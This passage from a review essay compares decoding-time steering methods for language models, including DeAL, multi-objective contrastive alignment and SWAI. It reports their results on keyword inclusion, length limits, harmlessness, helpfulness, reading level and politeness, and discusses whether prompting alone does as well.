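The main weakness of ARGS is that it scores unfinished text as if it were complete. Looking ahead avoids this by using the score of one greedy continuation to estimate the value function. The estimate is crude, because one continuation can't reveal an outcome that occurs only one time in ten, but it needs no training.

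Huang and colleagues first tested DeAL on three small models trained to follow instructions. They prompted each model to write a sentence containing three to five given words. DeAL raised the share of sentences containing every word from 62% to 80% for Falcon-7B, from 71% to 85% for MPT-7B and from 30% to 51% for Dolly-3B. The prompt was the same with and without DeAL, so these gains come from the decoding.

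In the next test, the models had to summarise 176 news passages in at most ten words:

| Method | Falcon: within limit | Falcon: faithful to source | MPT: within limit | MPT: faithful to source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 16% | 79% | 3% | 86% |
| DeAL only | 44% | 48% | 53% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 72% | 53% | 86% |

Without the instruction, the models tend to write longer summaries, so few of the top candidates DeAL chooses from lead to a good short one. Falcon's faithfulness drops sharply as a result. The instruction improves the candidates and the change of logits selects among them, so there is a better case for combining the two than for choosing between them.

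For harmlessness and helpfulness there is no simple check, so Huang and colleagues trained small reward models on human preferences. People then judged the answers of MPT-7B:

| Method | Harmful requests answered harmlessly | Other requests answered helpfully |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 33% |
| Safety prompt | 63% | 60% |
| DeAL, harmlessness reward | 100% | 23% |
| DeAL, helpfulness reward | 20% | 77% |
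| DeAL, one reward trained on both | 100% | 67% |

All the scores in this experiment match multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 requests per test. The improvement in harmlessness over the safety prompt is too large to be chance, but the gap between 60% and 67% in helpfulness would be only two answers. Using either reward alone also made the model worse at the other aim than using no method. Users can weight the two rewards to balance these aims without training a new model.

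Huang and colleagues also compared DeAL with ordinary training on the same reward, using Dolly-3B. The trained model gave harmless answers to 80% of harmful requests, and the model steered with DeAL did so for 83%. The trained model was more helpful, scoring 70% against 53%. Combining the two methods raised harmlessness to 93% and kept helpfulness at 70%.

A new aim therefore needs a new scoring function, which can take a minute to write or require thousands of human judgements. The lookahead also takes a lot of computation. With ten candidates and 32 tokens of lookahead for each, the program may generate 320 extra tokens to choose one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the slowdown and leave it for later work.

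### Several aims at once

Fu and colleagues turn a reward into a pair of prompts, so that the reward model isn't needed during generation. Their method, multi-objective contrastive alignment, first has the model write several answers to a few requests. A reward model ranks them, and the best and worst serve as examples for writing even better and even worse ones. After about three rounds, the range of rewards stops growing. A stronger model such as GPT-4 then uses the best and worst answers to write two instructions, one that would encourage good answers and one that would encourage bad ones.

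During generation, the program runs the model under both prompts for every aim and combines the ratios between the resulting probabilities:

new p(token) ∝ w₁ × (p_good,1 / p_bad,1) + w₂ × (p_good,2 / p_bad,2)

The user chooses the weights w. A plausibility cutoff removes unlikely tokens. Steering toward two aims takes four passes through the model per token, and steering toward three takes six.

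Adding ratios has different effects from averaging logits, the method for which Shi and colleagues proved their results. Suppose the two weights are equal, and a token has a ratio of 4 for helpfulness and 1/4 for harmlessness. Its score is 2.1, more than twice that of a token with a ratio of 1 for both. Averaging the logarithms instead would give the two tokens equal scores. The formula therefore tends to favour tokens that suit one aim very well, even if they are equally bad for the other.

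On Phi-2, a small model without chat training, using a contrast for one aim at a time raised the helpfulness reward from 1.43 to 1.76 and the harmlessness reward from −0.53 to −0.20. When Fu and colleagues steered for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour together, all three scores rose. The gains were smaller on Llama 2 models already trained with reinforcement learning for each aim, where helpfulness rose from 2.68 to 2.86 and harmlessness from 2.77 to 2.80.

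They did include the control that *SDA* lacks, which keeps the encouraging prompts but removes the contrast. Without the contrast, Phi-2 reached worse combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness throughout the range of weights, so the contrast helped beyond what the prompts did alone. However, this comparison covers only one model and used reward models for scoring. The harmlessness scorer agreed with human preferences only 74% of the time, so people might not notice some of the gains.

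### One rule, a new word table for each aim

An and colleagues' word-statistics method, SWAI, uses the same rule for every aim and changes only its table of token scores. Each score compares how often a token appears in text with the desired trait and in text without it. Rare tokens get less weight because their counts are unreliable. At each generation step, SWAI takes the 100 most probable tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the half with the highest scores. This multiplies the odds of a boosted token against an unboosted one by about 4.5.

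The original tests, from January 2026, covered reading level, politeness and toxicity. On Llama 3.1 8B, a GPT-4o judge recognised the intended reading level in 84.5% of texts written with SWAI, compared with 37.1% for a prompt and 35.1% for DExperts. For politeness, the figures were 77.2%, 56.7% and 68.8%, respectively. Three human readers also recognised the intended reading level in 63% to 78% of the texts, depending on the level, so GPT-4o isn't the only judge that can detect the effect.

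The comparison with prompting is much less impressive than it looks, because An and colleagues used a version of Llama that had not been trained to follow instructions. The prompt did hardly better than guessing among the three reading levels, which would be right about a third of the time, but this is unsurprising for such a model. The obvious comparison would be the chat version of the same model with the same prompt.

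The toxicity test measures whether a model can produce toxic text on request, which is an odd measure of safety. The prompt produced toxic text in only 0.5% of the cases that called for it, compared with 38.5% for SWAI and 58.3% for DExperts. SWAI made fewer mistakes than DExperts in producing toxic text when it wasn't called for, but DExperts scored slightly higher on F1, which combines both kinds of mistake (0.585 against 0.552).

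One of their experiments supports the second step of the objection. Shuffling the scores in the tables lowered accuracy by 25 to 46 percentage points. Using the table for advanced text when the target was elementary text lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 9.5%. The general rule is useful only with a table made for the particular aim, and each table needs a collection of labelled text.

A fixed table also limits what these methods can steer toward. Words like "people" and "very" are more typical of elementary English whatever the subject, so a table can favor them everywhere. But no such table could teach a model that Olympia is the capital of Washington State, because "Olympia" is the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. One of SWAI's elementary texts, about the Amazon, uses suitably simple words but mentions other rainforests "in other parts of Africa", which wrongly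 implies that the Amazon is in Africa, and the table can't correct that kind of error.

### Three meanings of "general"

These methods do have a general way to steer, if "general" refers to the form of the edit. All the methods in this section fit the common template or come close to it. The right change to the logits can produce any distribution over answers, but finding that change is still the hard part.

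If "general" means that the aim is easy to change, the methods vary widely:

| Method | What a new aim needs | Aims tested | Better than a comparable prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context Steering | A sentence | Personalisation, reducing bias | Yes, in ratings of personalisation |
| SDA | An instruction and a judge for the aim | Empathy, summaries, honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness | Not tested |
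| DeAL | A scoring function | Keywords, length, harmlessness, helpfulness | Yes, on small models |
| Multi-objective contrastive alignment | A reward model and two generated prompts | Helpfulness, harmlessness, humour | Yes, on Phi-2 |
| SWAI | Labelled text | Reading level, politeness, toxicity | Only on models without instruction training |

Context Steering is the most direct counterexample to this objection, because users can state a new aim in their own words. SDA also allows this if its judge can grade the aim. DeAL is equally flexible for anything a short program can check. The objection partly holds for aims that need a reward model or labelled text, and fully holds for SafeDecoding and DExperts, which need newly trained models. DoLa is the clearest example in support of the objection. Its users can choose among layers, but there is no reason to think that any layer represents the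 opposite of politeness or brevity.

Perhaps a better objection than the original is that someone still has to choose the aim in every case. Xia and Deng gave each dataset its own instruction, so their program always had the right one for the kind of request. A real chatbot might get a request for sympathy, then one for a summary, then a dangerous one. SDA would adjust the strength each time, but it wouldn't select the instruction. A classifier could choose the instruction, or the program could use one broad instruction for everything. Neither would be hard to build, but these experiments don't show how well either would work.

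The objection is strongest if "general" means reliable across aims. DeAL's harmlessness reward made answers less helpful. SDA made a few models less harmless, and the steering strength that worked best for one aim was too high for another. Si and colleagues' combinations of methods failed to improve several traits without side effects, and ROSE lowered scores on tests unrelated to safety. Rewriting a sentence can be enough to change the aim, but each change requires new tests and perhaps a new steering strength.

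### Is a good prompt enough?

A prompt can already express any aim that someone can put into words, so flexible steering is worth the extra computing only if it works better than prompting. The best evidence for this is DeAL's tests with keywords and length limits. Adding steering to the same instruction greatly improved the results, and a program could count the successes without a judge. Context Steering and multi-objective contrastive alignment also did better than their own prompts, but on less objective measures.

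The models tested in all five papers are now old or small, and none was released in 2026. Amplifying an instruction helps less when a model already follows instructions well. If an instruction alone raised the probability of "push" to 0.95, amplification could add at most 0.05. A method such as DeAL might still help wherever a model reliably breaks a rule that a program can check, but the program could instead check the finished answer and have the model try again. Huang and colleagues tried something similar for harmlessness, generating several candidate answers and picking the one with the highest reward. This gave harmless answers to only 40% of harmful requests, compared with 100% for DeAL. However, their candidates came from beam search, which tends to produce near copies, so asking a current model to revise its answer could work much better.

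Steering lets a user set the strength of an effect numerically, which is hard to do with a prompt. The user can choose a strength of 0.5 or 1.5, or an effect slightly weaker than plain prompting, while an instruction like "be somewhat more personal" is vague and may have a different effect each time. Numerical control would be useful for a product with a slider for tone or reading level, but it is less obviously useful for factuality, since users are unlikely to want an intermediate amount.

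A fair test would compare an amplified instruction with the same instruction without amplification, a carefully revised version of it, and a request to check and rewrite the answer. Each method should get the same amount of compute, because a method that runs the model twice per token should have to beat two attempts with a plain prompt.
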